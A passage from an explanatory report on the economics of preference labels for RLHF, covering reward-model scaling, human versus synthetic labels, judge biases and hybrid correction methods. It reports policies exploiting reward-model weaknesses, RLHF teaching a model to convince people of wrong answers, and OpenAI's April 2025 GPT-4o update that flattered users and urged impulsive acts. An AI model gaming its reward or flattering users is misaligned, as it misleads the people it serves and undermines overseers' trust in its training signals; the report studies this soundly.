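Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad and colleagues have since proposed one. If M is the number of comparisons, the largest improvement in true score that a reward model can support is roughly

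gain = a + b √(log M)

with a and b fitted to the data. They tested this with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again labelled by a model, and the formula explained about 95% to 99% of the variation. It held up when random errors changed a third of the labels.

M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so even perfect labels can only identify the best of those. The best answer improves slowly as the number of random draws grows. If answer quality follows a bell curve, the best of 100 is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is only 3.9 above.

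Going from 600 comparisons to 1,200 takes 600 more labels. Going from 150,000 to 300,000 takes 250 times as many and, on the fitted curve, gives about three quarters as much improvement. A plain logarithm, where every doubling adds the same amount, fits almost as well. On either curve, more labels always help, but each further improvement takes far more labels than the last. The experiment only used the reward model to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers, or to reweight them. Aouad and colleagues leave human labels and policy training to future work.

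*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites an estimate by Stiennon and colleagues that doubling their set of human-labeled summary comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%, up to 65,000 examples. If that rate continued, going from 65,000 labels to Llama 2's 1.4 million would add about 5% and cost $1.3 million at a dollar per label.

The accuracy of Llama 2's reward models was still rising at 2.9 million examples, about twice as many as Meta had collected itself. This is the best evidence that accuracy keeps improving with very large numbers of human labels. But Meta kept collecting labels on newer versions of the policy, so some of the improvement may have come from having newer labels, not just more of them.

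### When 10,000 labels beat 140,000

Shen, Sharma and Qin also trained reward models on four public datasets. In one category of RewardBench, 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, beat 140,000 from HH-RLHF, which compares responses from Anthropic's early assistants. They don't name the category, but it was probably safety, where SafeRLHF led at every size. HH-RLHF led on reasoning. They started from a version of Llama 2 that Meta had already trained on part of HH-RLHF, so the model had less to learn from those labels, although they report similar results with other models.

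This is good evidence that relevance can matter more than size, but it doesn't show that size is unimportant once the labels are relevant. Each doubling of SafeRLHF raised a reward model's accuracy on new examples of the same kind by 2.4% to 4.7%, the largest gain among the four datasets. A reward model needed at least half of SafeRLHF to reach 95% of its final accuracy, but only 10–25% of HH-RLHF. A developer may therefore have more labels than needed on one subject and too few on another.

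The researchers then reversed 30% of the labels at random. By the square rule for noisy labels, this leaves (1 − 2 × 0.3)² = 16% of the information, about as much as discarding five labels in six. The reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, but guessing already gives 50% accuracy. A reward model with a best accuracy of 70% would keep 71% of it by guessing, so the lowest result, 79% on HH-RLHF, may be close to guessing. The higher results suggest that many of the labels were redundant.

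### Why policies stop improving

A more accurate reward model is only useful if it produces a better policy. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, studied both reward models and policies in *Does RLHF Scale?* They trained more than 20 models, with reward models and policies of 9 to 200 billion parameters.

One test of reward-model data used solutions to about 11,000 maths questions, with each solution marked right or wrong. More data made the reward model better at picking a correct solution from 4 or 64 attempts. For the same amount of data, having more questions helped more than having more solutions per question. These labels recorded correctness, so the result may not apply to preference labels, where people disagree and make mistakes.

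They also trained policies on more than 200,000 prompts. The reward kept rising, but scores on maths and programming tests rose quickly and then levelled off. A larger reward model helped a little. With four answers per prompt, the policy's average on five tests went from 50.7% before reinforcement learning to 52.3% with a reward model of 9 billion parameters and 53.5% with one of 32 billion. But on a test of general preferences, the policy trained with the smaller reward model did better. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger one had learned the noise in its training labels.

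Larger policies benefited less. With the same reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one. Hou and colleagues suspect that inaccurate rewards or the optimisation method cause the plateau. They did not test whether more human preference labels would raise the plateau.

A ByteDance study points to inaccurate rewards. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) added 5 million new training prompts to an existing 1 million, and the policy did no better. The policy's answers scored higher than the reference answers on about 90% of the new prompts. But when the researchers read a sample, they found that many of the high-scoring answers were worse and that the policy had exploited weaknesses in the reward model.

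They then kept only the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts, where the policy had more to learn and less opportunity to exploit the reward model. The policy trained on these and the original prompts kept improving past the point where training on the original prompts alone levelled off. Keeping 20% or 50% instead made the results worse.

How long training helped depended on the source of the reward. Scores rose throughout training when a program checked the answers, for about 2,800 steps when a model compared them with known correct answers, and for only about 2,100 steps with a conventional reward model. More prompts gave the policy more chances to exploit a faulty reward. ByteDance's result is therefore compatible with a shortage of good preference labels, since better labels are one way to make the reward more accurate.

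However, a reward model's accuracy on a fixed test doesn't reliably predict how good a policy it will produce. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to judge pairs of stories and then used the judges to train policies. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate at every size. But in seven of eight comparisons, judges that answered immediately produced the better policy, as measured by its highest rating during training.

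Training raised the accuracy of one of the reasoning judges, which has 4 billion parameters, from 60.0% to 83.2%. A policy trained with the improved judge peaked at a rating of 803, on a scale like the one used in chess, then fell to 501 by the end of the run. A policy trained with the untrained version of the judge had a lower peak but was rated 542 at the same step.

A larger model rated all the policies. It also answered immediately, so it may have favoured policies trained by judges that did the same. A limited check with a different rater was inconclusive. Still, the experiment suggests one reason why a more accurate reward model can fail to produce a better policy. The accuracy test used human-written stories, but during training the judges had to score whatever the policy learned to write. A developer that adds labels on familiar outputs may improve the test score without correcting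 the errors that the policy will exploit.

These studies suggest that the number of labels limits performance at first, up to several thousand relevant comparisons or perhaps tens of thousands. After that, more labels of the same kind help only a little, and it matters more whether the labels cover the policy's current outputs and whether the judgements are right.

### Equal budgets

Lee and colleagues found that the same number of human and AI labels trained equally good policies for summaries and helpful conversation. But a fixed budget buys far more AI labels. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) at Georgia Tech compared what the same amount of money buys by training three open models (Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B) to give helpful answers and to summarise Reddit posts.

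They set the price of a human example at $1.30. That figure comes from an earlier project in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers from a model, which cost at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 examples. The figure covers only the workers' pay.

A synthetic example cost 1.02 cents for helpfulness and 1.94 cents for summaries. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the prompt and two answers, writing as a randomly chosen character to vary the prompts. A larger model, Qwen 3 32B, then compared the answers 32 times in random order, and the majority vote became the label. This judging accounted for about 99% of the cost. For helpfulness, a single vote matched the majority 92% of the time on average. By the square rule, one vote would therefore have kept about 70% of the information at a small fraction of the price.

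| Budget | Human examples | Synthetic conversations | Synthetic summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | 39,000 | 21,000 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 52,000 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

The researchers first trained each model to imitate the preferred answers, then trained it on the pairs with DPO. They used another language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, to compare each model's answers to 2,048 new prompts with reference answers from existing datasets. They ran every combination twice, with different samples of data, and both runs showed the same pattern.

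Synthetic data did at least as well as human data at every budget up to $1,000. On helpfulness, most of the improvement came within the first few hundred dollars. By $1,000, Llama's and Qwen's win rates had levelled off, and Olmo's had fallen from 87.6% to 79.4%. The share of Olmo's answers that ended mid-sentence had also risen, from 5.5% to 17.5%. On summaries, most of the improvement came within the first $100.

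Human data barely helped at these budgets, but improved results considerably at $13,000. For helpfulness, the main human dataset was NVIDIA's HelpSteer3. With 10,000 of its examples, Llama and Qwen passed the best result from synthetic data, but Olmo didn't. On summaries, human data never matched synthetic data. Llama's win rate reached 59% with human data and 72% with synthetic data.

Qwen could already summarise before training, and a small amount of human data made it worse:

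| Human examples | Cost | Qwen's win rate on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 31% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 10,000 | $13,000 | 52% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a few hundred examples damaged a skill the model already had and that it took thousands more to build a better one. Qwen needed $7,800 worth of human data just to return to its original performance.

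The choice of human dataset mattered too. Training on preferences inferred from Reddit scores made all three models worse, even after the researchers restricted the data to suitable forums and clear score differences. HH-RLHF did better than the Reddit data but worse than HelpSteer3, although the test prompts for helpfulness came from HH-RLHF's own collection.

The researchers also split $13,000 between human and synthetic data. They spent 95% to 99% of it on human data, because a human example cost about 130 times as much as a synthetic conversation. At 95%, the helpfulness mixture contained 9,500 human examples and about 64,000 synthetic ones. On average, no mixture clearly beat the better source used alone, and some did worse than both. On summaries, Llama scored 52% to 56% with the mixtures, below the 59% it reached with human data alone. Banerjee and colleagues recommend committing to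 one source.

### How far the result reaches

Human data was at a large disadvantage at budgets up to $1,000, because the money bought at most 769 human examples. Gao and colleagues' reward models needed about 2,000 comparisons to do much better than chance. Those models were smaller and older, so the threshold may be different here, but Qwen's results also suggest that a few hundred examples can be too few to help. A developer with only $1,000 should probably buy synthetic data because that budget buys so few human labels, but this doesn't mean that a machine label is worth as much as a human one.

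The result also depends on the price. Banerjee and colleagues reached the same conclusions at prices from $1.00 to $1.60 per human example, but actual prices vary much more. Liu and colleagues estimated 10 to 70 cents per label for Skywork-Reward-V2. At 10 cents, the 10,000 human examples that outperformed synthetic data on helpfulness for Llama and Qwen would cost $1,000 instead of $13,000. A specialist's comparison might cost $50, and at that price $13,000 would buy only 260. A developer with a similar task could also download the human datasets that Banerjee and colleagues used for free.

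Only a model judged the final policies on the full test. To check its judgments, two of the researchers labelled 50 comparisons for each task. On helpfulness, they agreed with each other 80% of the time and with the model 72% and 76% of the time. On summaries, they agreed with each other 60% of the time and with the model 78% and 66% of the time. With 50 comparisons, each figure has a standard error of about 6 or 7 percentage points, so this check can't rule out a moderate bias in the model's judgments.

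A bias seems more likely on summaries. The researchers told the judge to give no weight to whether a summary captured the writer's tone or sounded human, and to reject long or badly formatted summaries even if they covered more. Models trained on human data wrote 213 tokens on average, compared with 92 for those trained on synthetic data. The original annotators had followed different instructions, so human data may have done worse partly because the judging standard changed.

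The two kinds of data also differed in who wrote the answers. Stiennon and colleagues' annotators compared summaries written by people and by models from around 2020, while a much newer model wrote the synthetic ones. Because training began by imitating the preferred answers, better answers would have helped even if the labels had been equally good. Neither kind of data was on-policy for the three models, but a version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote the synthetic answers, so they may have suited that model better. The study compares whole datasets of prompts, answers and labels, so it can't isolate the value of the human judgement.

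The limit on synthetic data is uncertain for a similar reason. One small model wrote all the examples and one model labelled them. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models might reach a higher limit, or the same one at a different cost. They also didn't train on more than $1,000 of synthetic data, so the limit is inferred from curves that had already flattened.

We can infer little about targeted methods such as RLTHF from the mixtures' failure, because the researchers pooled human and synthetic data without choosing which pairs people should judge. Banerjee and colleagues propose testing whether a small amount of targeted human data could raise the synthetic ceiling more cheaply.

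### An experiment that would settle the question

A fair test would have people and machines label answers from the same policy to the same prompts. It would start several copies of one current model and give each the same total budget, including the cost of managing annotators and running judges. After every round, each copy would write new pairs of answers, so that all the labels stayed on-policy. The copies would differ only in how the developer spent the money:

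- People label randomly chosen pairs.
- People label half as many pairs, with twice as much time for each.
- A strong judge labels every pair.
- The judge labels every pair, and people relabel a random sample.
- The judge labels every pair, and people relabel the ones it is most likely to have got wrong.

The researchers would repeat this at, say, $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000, on one task that most readers can judge and one that needs experts. People who had given no training labels would compare the results without knowing which policy produced which answer.

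This last step is expensive. Suppose perfect judges would prefer one policy's answers 52% of the time. They would need 2,500 comparisons to put that lead two standard errors above an even split. Raters who agree with each other only 63% of the time would need about 9,600, which would cost about $12,500 at $1.30 each for a single pair of policies. This cost helps explain why researchers usually have a model judge the outcome.

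If quantity is the main limit, the policy trained on randomly chosen human labels should keep improving between $10,000 and $100,000, and should beat the policy trained on labels from annotators given twice as long. If reliability is the limit, the policy trained on the slower annotators' labels should do better, especially on the expert task. If using the judge alone works as well as either at every budget, human labels aren't the bottleneck for that task. The case for hybrid methods would be strongest if relabelling the doubtful pairs beat both relabelling random pairs and using the judge alone.

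## Errors that more machine labels cannot remove

A judge model can label as many pairs as a developer can afford, and the extra labels average out its random errors but not its consistent ones. If a judge gives long answers too much credit, a reward model will learn that preference more precisely from a million of its labels than from a thousand.

A common rule of thumb is that human labels are noisier but less biased than machine labels. Lambert, in *Lecture 7* of his course, traces it to the early debates over AI feedback. A simple calculation based on this rule shows when a few human labels are more useful than any number of machine labels.

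### When a hundred human labels are enough

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer an answer set out as a list to one written in paragraphs. The expected error of an estimate based on n labels is

mean squared error = bias² + variance / n

The bias is the gap between the labels' long-run average and the right answer. The variance measures how much single labels scatter, and for a choice between two options that splits nearly evenly it is about 0.25. Assume that people choose the list 50% of the time and the judge chooses it 55% of the time. The question is about people's choices, so a random sample of those choices has no bias. The square root of the formula gives the typical error:

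| Number of labels | Typical error, human labels | Typical error, machine labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 7.1 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 5.2 points |
| 100,000 | 0.2 points | 5.0 points |

A hundred human labels are as accurate here as an unlimited number of machine labels. The break-even number is 0.25 / bias², so it rises to 625 for a judge that is off by 2 points and 2,500 for one that is off by 1 point. Banerjee and colleagues' budget of $1,000 bought 769 human examples, which is the break-even number for a bias of 1.8 points. If their judge's bias was smaller than that on most of what mattered, machine labels were the better buy.

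A reward model has to learn many such quantities at once, so it needs more human labels than this. The formula also leaves out what happens when a policy trains on the result. Random errors shrink the better answer's lead but usually don't reverse it, whereas a bias can put the worse answer ahead, and the policy then learns to produce more answers like it.

Asking the same judge repeatedly doesn't remove these errors. Banerjee and colleagues point out that their judge's consistency over 32 votes doesn't show that it reflects human preferences. The judge they compared with people was a different model, which scored the finished policies.

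### How biased the judges are

The size of the bias depends on the judge and the task. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue systems, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the answer in the top position by 4.74%, while people had a slight bias against it (−1.76%). A developer can cancel most of this bias by swapping the order of the answers.

Length bias is harder to deal with because people have it too. In the same test, model judges had a 17.3% bias towards longer responses and people had a 12.9% bias. If the aim is to predict people's choices, only the difference of 4.4 points is error. If the aim is to reward quality regardless of length, all of the judges' bias is error, and replacing them with people would remove only about a quarter of it.

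*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) had judges and people rate the verbosity of responses. The judges' ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with actual length, and people's had a correlation of 0.44. Squaring the correlations shows that length accounts for about 76% of the variation in the judges' ratings and 19% in people's. These were ratings of verbosity, not preference, but they suggest that judges rely on length where people respond to something else.

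The judges in the same study shared a bias. Their ratings of a model's behaviour tended to match the model's description of itself, but people's ratings of the same samples did not. Length, formatting and signs of enthusiasm didn't explain the match. Using several judges or reversing the order of the answers reduces the differences among judges, but doesn't remove a bias they share.

Judges can also prefer their own outputs. This bias is hard to measure because a judge's own text may really be better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) notes. *Play Favorites* (2025) therefore used human scores as a reference, and found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own outputs, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own. Controlling for length hardly changed the estimates. Since the bias differs between models, a panel of different models might cancel some of it.

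However, the panel would need to be quite varied. Research reviewed in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges also favour models from their own family, even when grading with a rubric, and models that behave like them. One suspected cause is that judges give higher marks to text that is more predictable to them. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tried to reduce the bias by changing the style of the responses and the data used in the judge's later training.

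*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) notes that model judges are now integral to training reward models, so these biases affect training as well as evaluation. A policy trained on a judge's labels may learn to write like the judge. If a related model then grades the policy's answers, the scores will rise whether or not people like the answers more.

### People are biased too

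The rule of thumb overstates how reliable human labels are. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, RLHF made a model better at convincing people of wrong answers, which showed how a policy can exploit raters' mistakes. A policy can also exploit raters' liking for agreement by telling them what they want to hear, a tendency called sycophancy. OpenAI released a strikingly sycophantic model in April 2025.

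OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

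The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers this signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But its early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI also thought that user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. Changes to the model's memory and fresher data may also have contributed. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and OpenAI didn't report how much of the effect came from the ratings.

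Developers have good reason to want user ratings, which are on-policy and cost almost nothing. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. If one in a hundred of them rated a single answer, OpenAI would collect 5 million ratings a week, more than three times the number of labels Meta collected for Llama 2. But users choose which answers to rate, and they rate them immediately. In its first statement, quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

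Before OpenAI released the update, its automated evaluations looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. But the trial measured success by ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which were partly the same kind of feedback that the model had trained on. A few expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

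This resembles the list example, with the testers as the small unbiased sample. The comparison is imperfect because the testers' doubts were subjective and OpenAI didn't report how often such doubts are wrong. Still, the episode shows that a large amount of human feedback can contain a shared error, just as machine labels can.

Whether labels are biased depends on the target they are meant to measure. Thumbs-up ratings may be an unbiased measure of what the users who give them like at that moment, but a biased measure of what would help those users over the following month. A medical specialist may judge safety accurately but be poor at judging which explanation patients can follow. Collecting more labels of either kind won't help the developer choose between targets.

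### Correcting a large sample with a small one

Once the developer has chosen a target and found people who can judge it, a small sample of their labels can correct a much larger set of machine labels. The method is prediction-powered inference, which *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) credits to Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023). It makes the same kind of correction as VRPO, here to an average:

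corrected average = average machine label + average of (human label − machine label) on the sample

Suppose a judge model compares answers from a new policy and an old one on 100,000 prompts, and picks the new policy's answer 62% of the time. People then label 500 of those pairs, chosen at random. On these, the judge picks the new policy in 315 cases (63%) and people pick it in 275 (55%). The human rate is 8 points lower, so the corrected estimate is 62 − 8 = 54%. The new policy is still better, but its lead over 50% is 4 points instead of 12.

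The human labels alone would have given 55%, so the machine labels are only worth including if they make the estimate more precise. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives its variance, which simplifies to

variance = p(1 − p) / N + (d − b²) / n

Here N is the number of machine labels, n is the number of human ones, p is the judge's average, b is its bias and d is the share of pairs on which it disagrees with people. With 100,000 machine labels the first term almost vanishes, and the disagreement rate decides how useful the judge is:

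| Pairs on which judge and people disagree | Standard error of corrected estimate | Human labels needed for the same precision without a judge |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 points | About 1,300 |
| 20% | 2.0 points | About 640 |
| 30% | 2.4 points | About 420 |

The 500 human labels alone give a standard error of 2.2 points, so adding a judge that disagrees with people on more than about a quarter of pairs makes the estimate worse. Many judges are close to that limit. In the studies by Lee and colleagues and Banerjee and colleagues, the larger judges disagreed with people on 22% to 34% of pairs. Some of this disagreement comes from noise in the human labels, so careful raters also make the machine labels more useful.

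A later version of the method, PPI++, gives the machine labels less weight when they are less informative. In the example with 20% disagreement, the best weight is about 0.62, which reduces the standard error to 1.8 points. Reaching that precision with human labels alone would take about 775 of them instead of 500. If each label costs $50 in specialist time, the method saves nearly $14,000.

The correction requires people to judge a random sample. Suppose the developer sends them only the hardest pairs, as RLTHF does, and the judge overrates the new policy by 20 points on those. The formula would give 62 − 20 = 42%, and the developer might discard a better policy. Choosing the pairs expected to improve the reward model most creates the same problem. One solution is to record each pair's chance of selection and weight the labels accordingly, so a pair ten times as likely to be chosen counts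 a tenth as much. This works only if every pair has some chance of selection. Most applications to AI evaluation assume that the sampling doesn't depend on earlier labels, although recent extensions relax this assumption.

A correct average can also hide errors that cancel out. If the judge overrates the new policy by 8 points on conversation and underrates it by 8 points on programming, its overall bias is zero when the two are equally common. People would have to sample each category to detect this. And the method corrects the judge towards whatever reference the developer supplies, so using thumbs-up ratings could make the judge more sycophantic.

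### Corrected labels in training

VRPO corrects a training loss in this way, using an auxiliary model's predictions. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) instead uses labels from a separate judge model, and relates its method to prediction-powered inference. If different models wrote the human-labelled and machine-labelled answers, the method reweights the human-labelled pairs to resemble the machine-labelled ones. The paper also derives a limit on how far the policy can fall short of the best one. The part of this limit due to the human sample depends on the rate at which the judge disagrees with people, divided by the number of human labels, so correcting a judge that disagrees half as often takes half as many human labels.

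In their main tests they reversed 40% of the labels in existing datasets to imitate a poor judge, then restored the original human labels for 20% of the pairs. In another test, a small language model acted as the judge and a larger one stood in for people. The table gives win rates against reference answers:

| Test | DPO on the mixed labels | DPO with the correction | DPO with every label correct |
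|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 40% of labels reversed | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Conversations, 40% of labels reversed | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Conversations, small model as judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

These results are less informative than they look. Reversing labels at random adds noise, whereas real judges' biases favour particular kinds of answer. The judges also disagreed with the reference labels on about 40% of pairs, well above the rate at which the unweighted correction stops helping in the example above. Xia and colleagues compared their method only with mixed labels and with a full set of correct ones, so human labels alone might have done as well or better.

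*DeDPO* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) included that comparison in a study of image generators, using 1,250 pairs of images labelled by humans and 3,750 labelled by a vision-language model. It scored the results with PickScore, an automatic measure of how much people would like an image. For the larger generator, SDXL, the average score was 22.57 with the human labels alone, 22.61 with both kinds mixed and 22.83 with the correction. Training on human labels for all 5,000 pairs gave 22.84.

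They also kept about 1,200 human labels and added more and more machine labels, this time with a smaller generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5. Ordinary DPO scored 21.76 with human labels alone, peaked at 21.82 with 8,000 machine-labelled pairs and fell to 21.69 with 98,000. With the correction, the score was 21.91 with 3,000 machine-labelled pairs, 21.96 with 38,000 and 21.89 with 98,000. The correction kept the score above the human-only result, but going from 3,000 to 98,000 machine-labelled pairs brought no lasting gain.

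The differences are small, and one result casts doubt on the smaller generator's scores. When Pham and colleagues replaced the judge with CLIP, an older model that agreed with people only about half the time, the corrected method still scored 21.90. CLIP's labels were no better than chance, so they can't have supplied useful preferences, and some of the improvement must have another cause. On SDXL, CLIP's labels added nothing to the human labels, as expected, which makes the gain there more convincing.

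In their derivation, correcting the loss amounts to multiplying the difference between the human label and the judge's label by the ratio of all pairs to human-labelled pairs, so a rater's mistake is multiplied too. That ratio is 4 for 1,250 human labels in 5,000 pairs, and about 83 for 1,200 in 99,000. The judge must not have trained on the human-labelled sample, because it would then match those labels unusually well, which would hide its bias.

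*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used about a hundred labels to remove a judge's bias and adjust its confidence before training began. A policy trained only on the judge's rewards gained 4.65 points on a set of maths problems, as much as it gained from training with the answer key. On problems that the policy mostly failed, the judge helped less than the answer key because the adjustment was no longer accurate. A correction measured on one set of outputs may therefore fail on another, and developers would have to repeat it as the policy changes.

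### What people still have to judge

Repeating the correction doesn't have to take many labels. If Meta had drawn a random sample of 500 pairs at each of Llama 2's 14 stages, it would have needed 7,000 human labels, or 0.5% of the number it collected. They would have cost about $9,000 at Banerjee and colleagues' price, or $350,000 at $50 each.

Somebody also has to decide what the labels should measure. OpenAI rewards answers for being correct, helpful and safe, for following its published rules and for being liked by users. How it weights these goals shapes the model's behaviour, and no judge can show that the weights are right without a standard to compare them with. *Synthetic Data*, Manning's summary of Lambert's chapter on the subject, also leaves setting objectives and creating benchmarks to people.

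Testing the finished policy independently requires new human labels, because the pairs used to correct the judge have already influenced the policy. OpenAI's experience suggests that some of the testing should also be open-ended. Its release checks in April 2025 did not test for sycophancy, though it has since said it is adding such a test. The only warning before that release came from people who had used the model at length and noticed a problem nobody had asked them to look for.

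## What hybrid methods add to the training pipeline

Hybrid methods need fewer human labels, but they add models to run, data to track, settings to tune and failures to watch for. Standard RLHF is already hard to run, so these additions matter more than they would in a simpler system.

### What standard RLHF costs to run

RLHF with PPO usually keeps four models in memory: the policy, the frozen reference model for the KL penalty, the reward model and a critic. The critic predicts the final reward from an unfinished output. PPO compares the actual reward with this prediction, so the policy learns from outputs that score higher or lower than predicted. *ReaL* (2024) counts six operations in each iteration. The policy generates outputs, the other three models each process them, and then the policy and the critic are trained.

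The reference and reward models take up much less memory than the other two. As Sheng, Wu and colleagues (2024) explain in *HybridFlow*, they need only their weights, while the policy and critic also need gradients and the optimiser's records. In a common setup, each weight takes 2 bytes. Training adds 2 bytes for its gradient and 12 for the optimiser, which keeps a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages. For models with 7 billion parameters, that gives:

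| Model | Trained during PPO? | Memory with PPO | Memory with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Yes | 112 GB | 112 GB |
| Critic | Yes | 112 GB | None |
| Reference model | No | 14 GB | 14 GB |
| Reward model | No | 14 GB | None |
| Total | | 252 GB | 126 GB |

At 70 billion parameters, PPO needs a total of 2,520 GB of memory, not counting the outputs. That requires 32 graphics processors (GPUs) with 80 GB each. Developers can reduce the GPU memory needed by moving some of the data to ordinary computer memory, which is slower.

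Generating outputs usually takes the most time. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *OpenRLHF*, timed each stage for 1,024 prompts, using 16 GPUs for the smaller model and 32 for the larger one:

| Stage | 7 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Generating outputs | 263 s (56%) | 2,253 s (50%) |
| Scoring them | 33 s (7%) | 323 s (7%) |
| Training policy and critic | 171 s (36%) | 1,801 s (40%) |
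| Copying new weights to the generating GPUs | 4 s (1%) | 112 s (2%) |

A model writes one token at a time, so an output of 500 tokens takes 500 consecutive steps, whereas scoring and training process the whole output at once. Outputs also differ in length, which leaves GPUs idle while the longest ones finish. *RLHFSpec* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed a million real chatbot conversations and found that the median reply had 378 tokens, but one in twenty had more than 1,373. In one of the paper's tests, one group of GPUs had 24 outputs left to finish and another had one. Moving five outputs to the second group raised the combined speed by 40%.

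Estimates of generation's share of training time vary with the software. Hu and colleagues measured 80% in an earlier profile, Wang and colleagues give more than 68%, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 60–70%. In Sheng and colleagues' system, generation and policy training together took only 59%.

Computing still costs much less than labels. At Hu and colleagues' speeds, one pass over 200,000 prompts takes about 410 GPU-hours for the smaller model and 7,800 for the larger one. If a GPU costs $2 an hour, that comes to about $800 and $16,000, while 200,000 labels at $1.30 each cost $260,000. Reasoning models produce much longer outputs, so computing would be a larger share of their training cost.

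### What each hybrid method adds

The methods add different kinds of work, and each can fail in a way that standard RLHF doesn't:

| Method | Extra models and data | Extra settings | New way to fail | Check that would catch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active selection | An ensemble of reward heads; many candidate answers per prompt | Number of heads and candidates; selection rule; labels per round | It selects pairs that people find confusing | Have people label some random pairs too, and compare their agreement on each kind |
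| Pseudo-labelling | A store of machine labels, with the model version that produced each | Confidence cut-off; ratio of machine to human labels; number of rounds | The reward model learns from its own confident mistakes | Have people label a random sample of the accepted pairs |
| Unsupervised pretraining | Unlabelled outputs; another training stage; sometimes reference answers | Choice of data; length of the stage | The model learns differences that don't matter to people | Train on the same labels without the extra stage, and compare accuracy on new human labels |
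| AI labelling with human correction | A judge and its instructions; a record of who or what gave each label | Weight of human labels; filter for the judge's labels; size of each human batch | The judge and the reward model share an error, so no pair looks doubtful | Have people label a random sample from each type of prompt, including confident cases |

Active selection may not need more computing than the offline baseline, even though it generates more answers per label. DeepMind's algorithm generates 16 answers for each of 128 prompts in every round of 64 labels, or 32 answers per label. The offline baseline generates two answers to collect each label and two more per prompt when it trains the policy. DeepMind's algorithm therefore generates about 640,000 answers for 20,000 labels, compared with 800,000 answers for the baseline's 200,000 labels.

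The settings also need tuning. RLTHF repeats each human label several times, and Xu and colleagues found that one copy and eight copies both gave worse results than a number in between. The best values also changed during training, so they recommend starting with more copies and a stricter filter, then reducing both. Collecting the human labels in several batches raised accuracy by up to 4.2% compared with collecting them all at once, but they recommend only about two batches because each additional one uses more GPU time and requires waiting for annotators again.

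Tuning uses some of the labels that the method saves. A developer needs roughly 1,000 human test labels to measure a reward model's accuracy with a standard error of 1 percentage point when that accuracy is about 88%. Standard RLHF also needs a test set, but a method with more settings depends on it more. Repeatedly choosing settings on the same test set also inflates the final score.

### How one bad threshold spreads

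Suppose a developer uses pseudo-labels and accepts every pair with a score gap of at least 2.2 points, which means 90% confidence if the scores are accurate. This works in the first round. After retraining, however, the reward model's score gaps are twice as wide as they should be. The fault would spread like this:

1. **Reward model.** A pair with a gap of 3 points appears to have a 95% chance of a correct label. The correct gap is 1.5, so the real chance is 82%. If the developer accepts 50,000 such pairs, about 9,100 of the labels will be wrong instead of the expected 2,400. The usual accuracy test doesn't reveal the problem, because doubling every gap leaves each pair in the same order.
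2. **Policy.** Suppose many of the wrong labels favour longer answers. The next reward model learns to reward length, and the policy starts writing more. If the new model's scores are also twice as large as they should be, the effect is the same as halving β, so the KL penalty does less to hold the policy back.
3. **Next round's data.** New pairs now contain longer answers than people ever judged. The reward model confidently prefers the longest, so these pairs pass the threshold and never reach a person. Longer outputs also make generation, already the slowest stage, take more time.

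The check described earlier, in which people label 200 of the accepted pairs, would catch this in the first step. They would contradict about 36 of the labels, compared with an expected total of about 10. At $1.30 per label, the check costs $260. Rescaling the rewards before PPO would restore the KL penalty but leave the wrong labels in the data.

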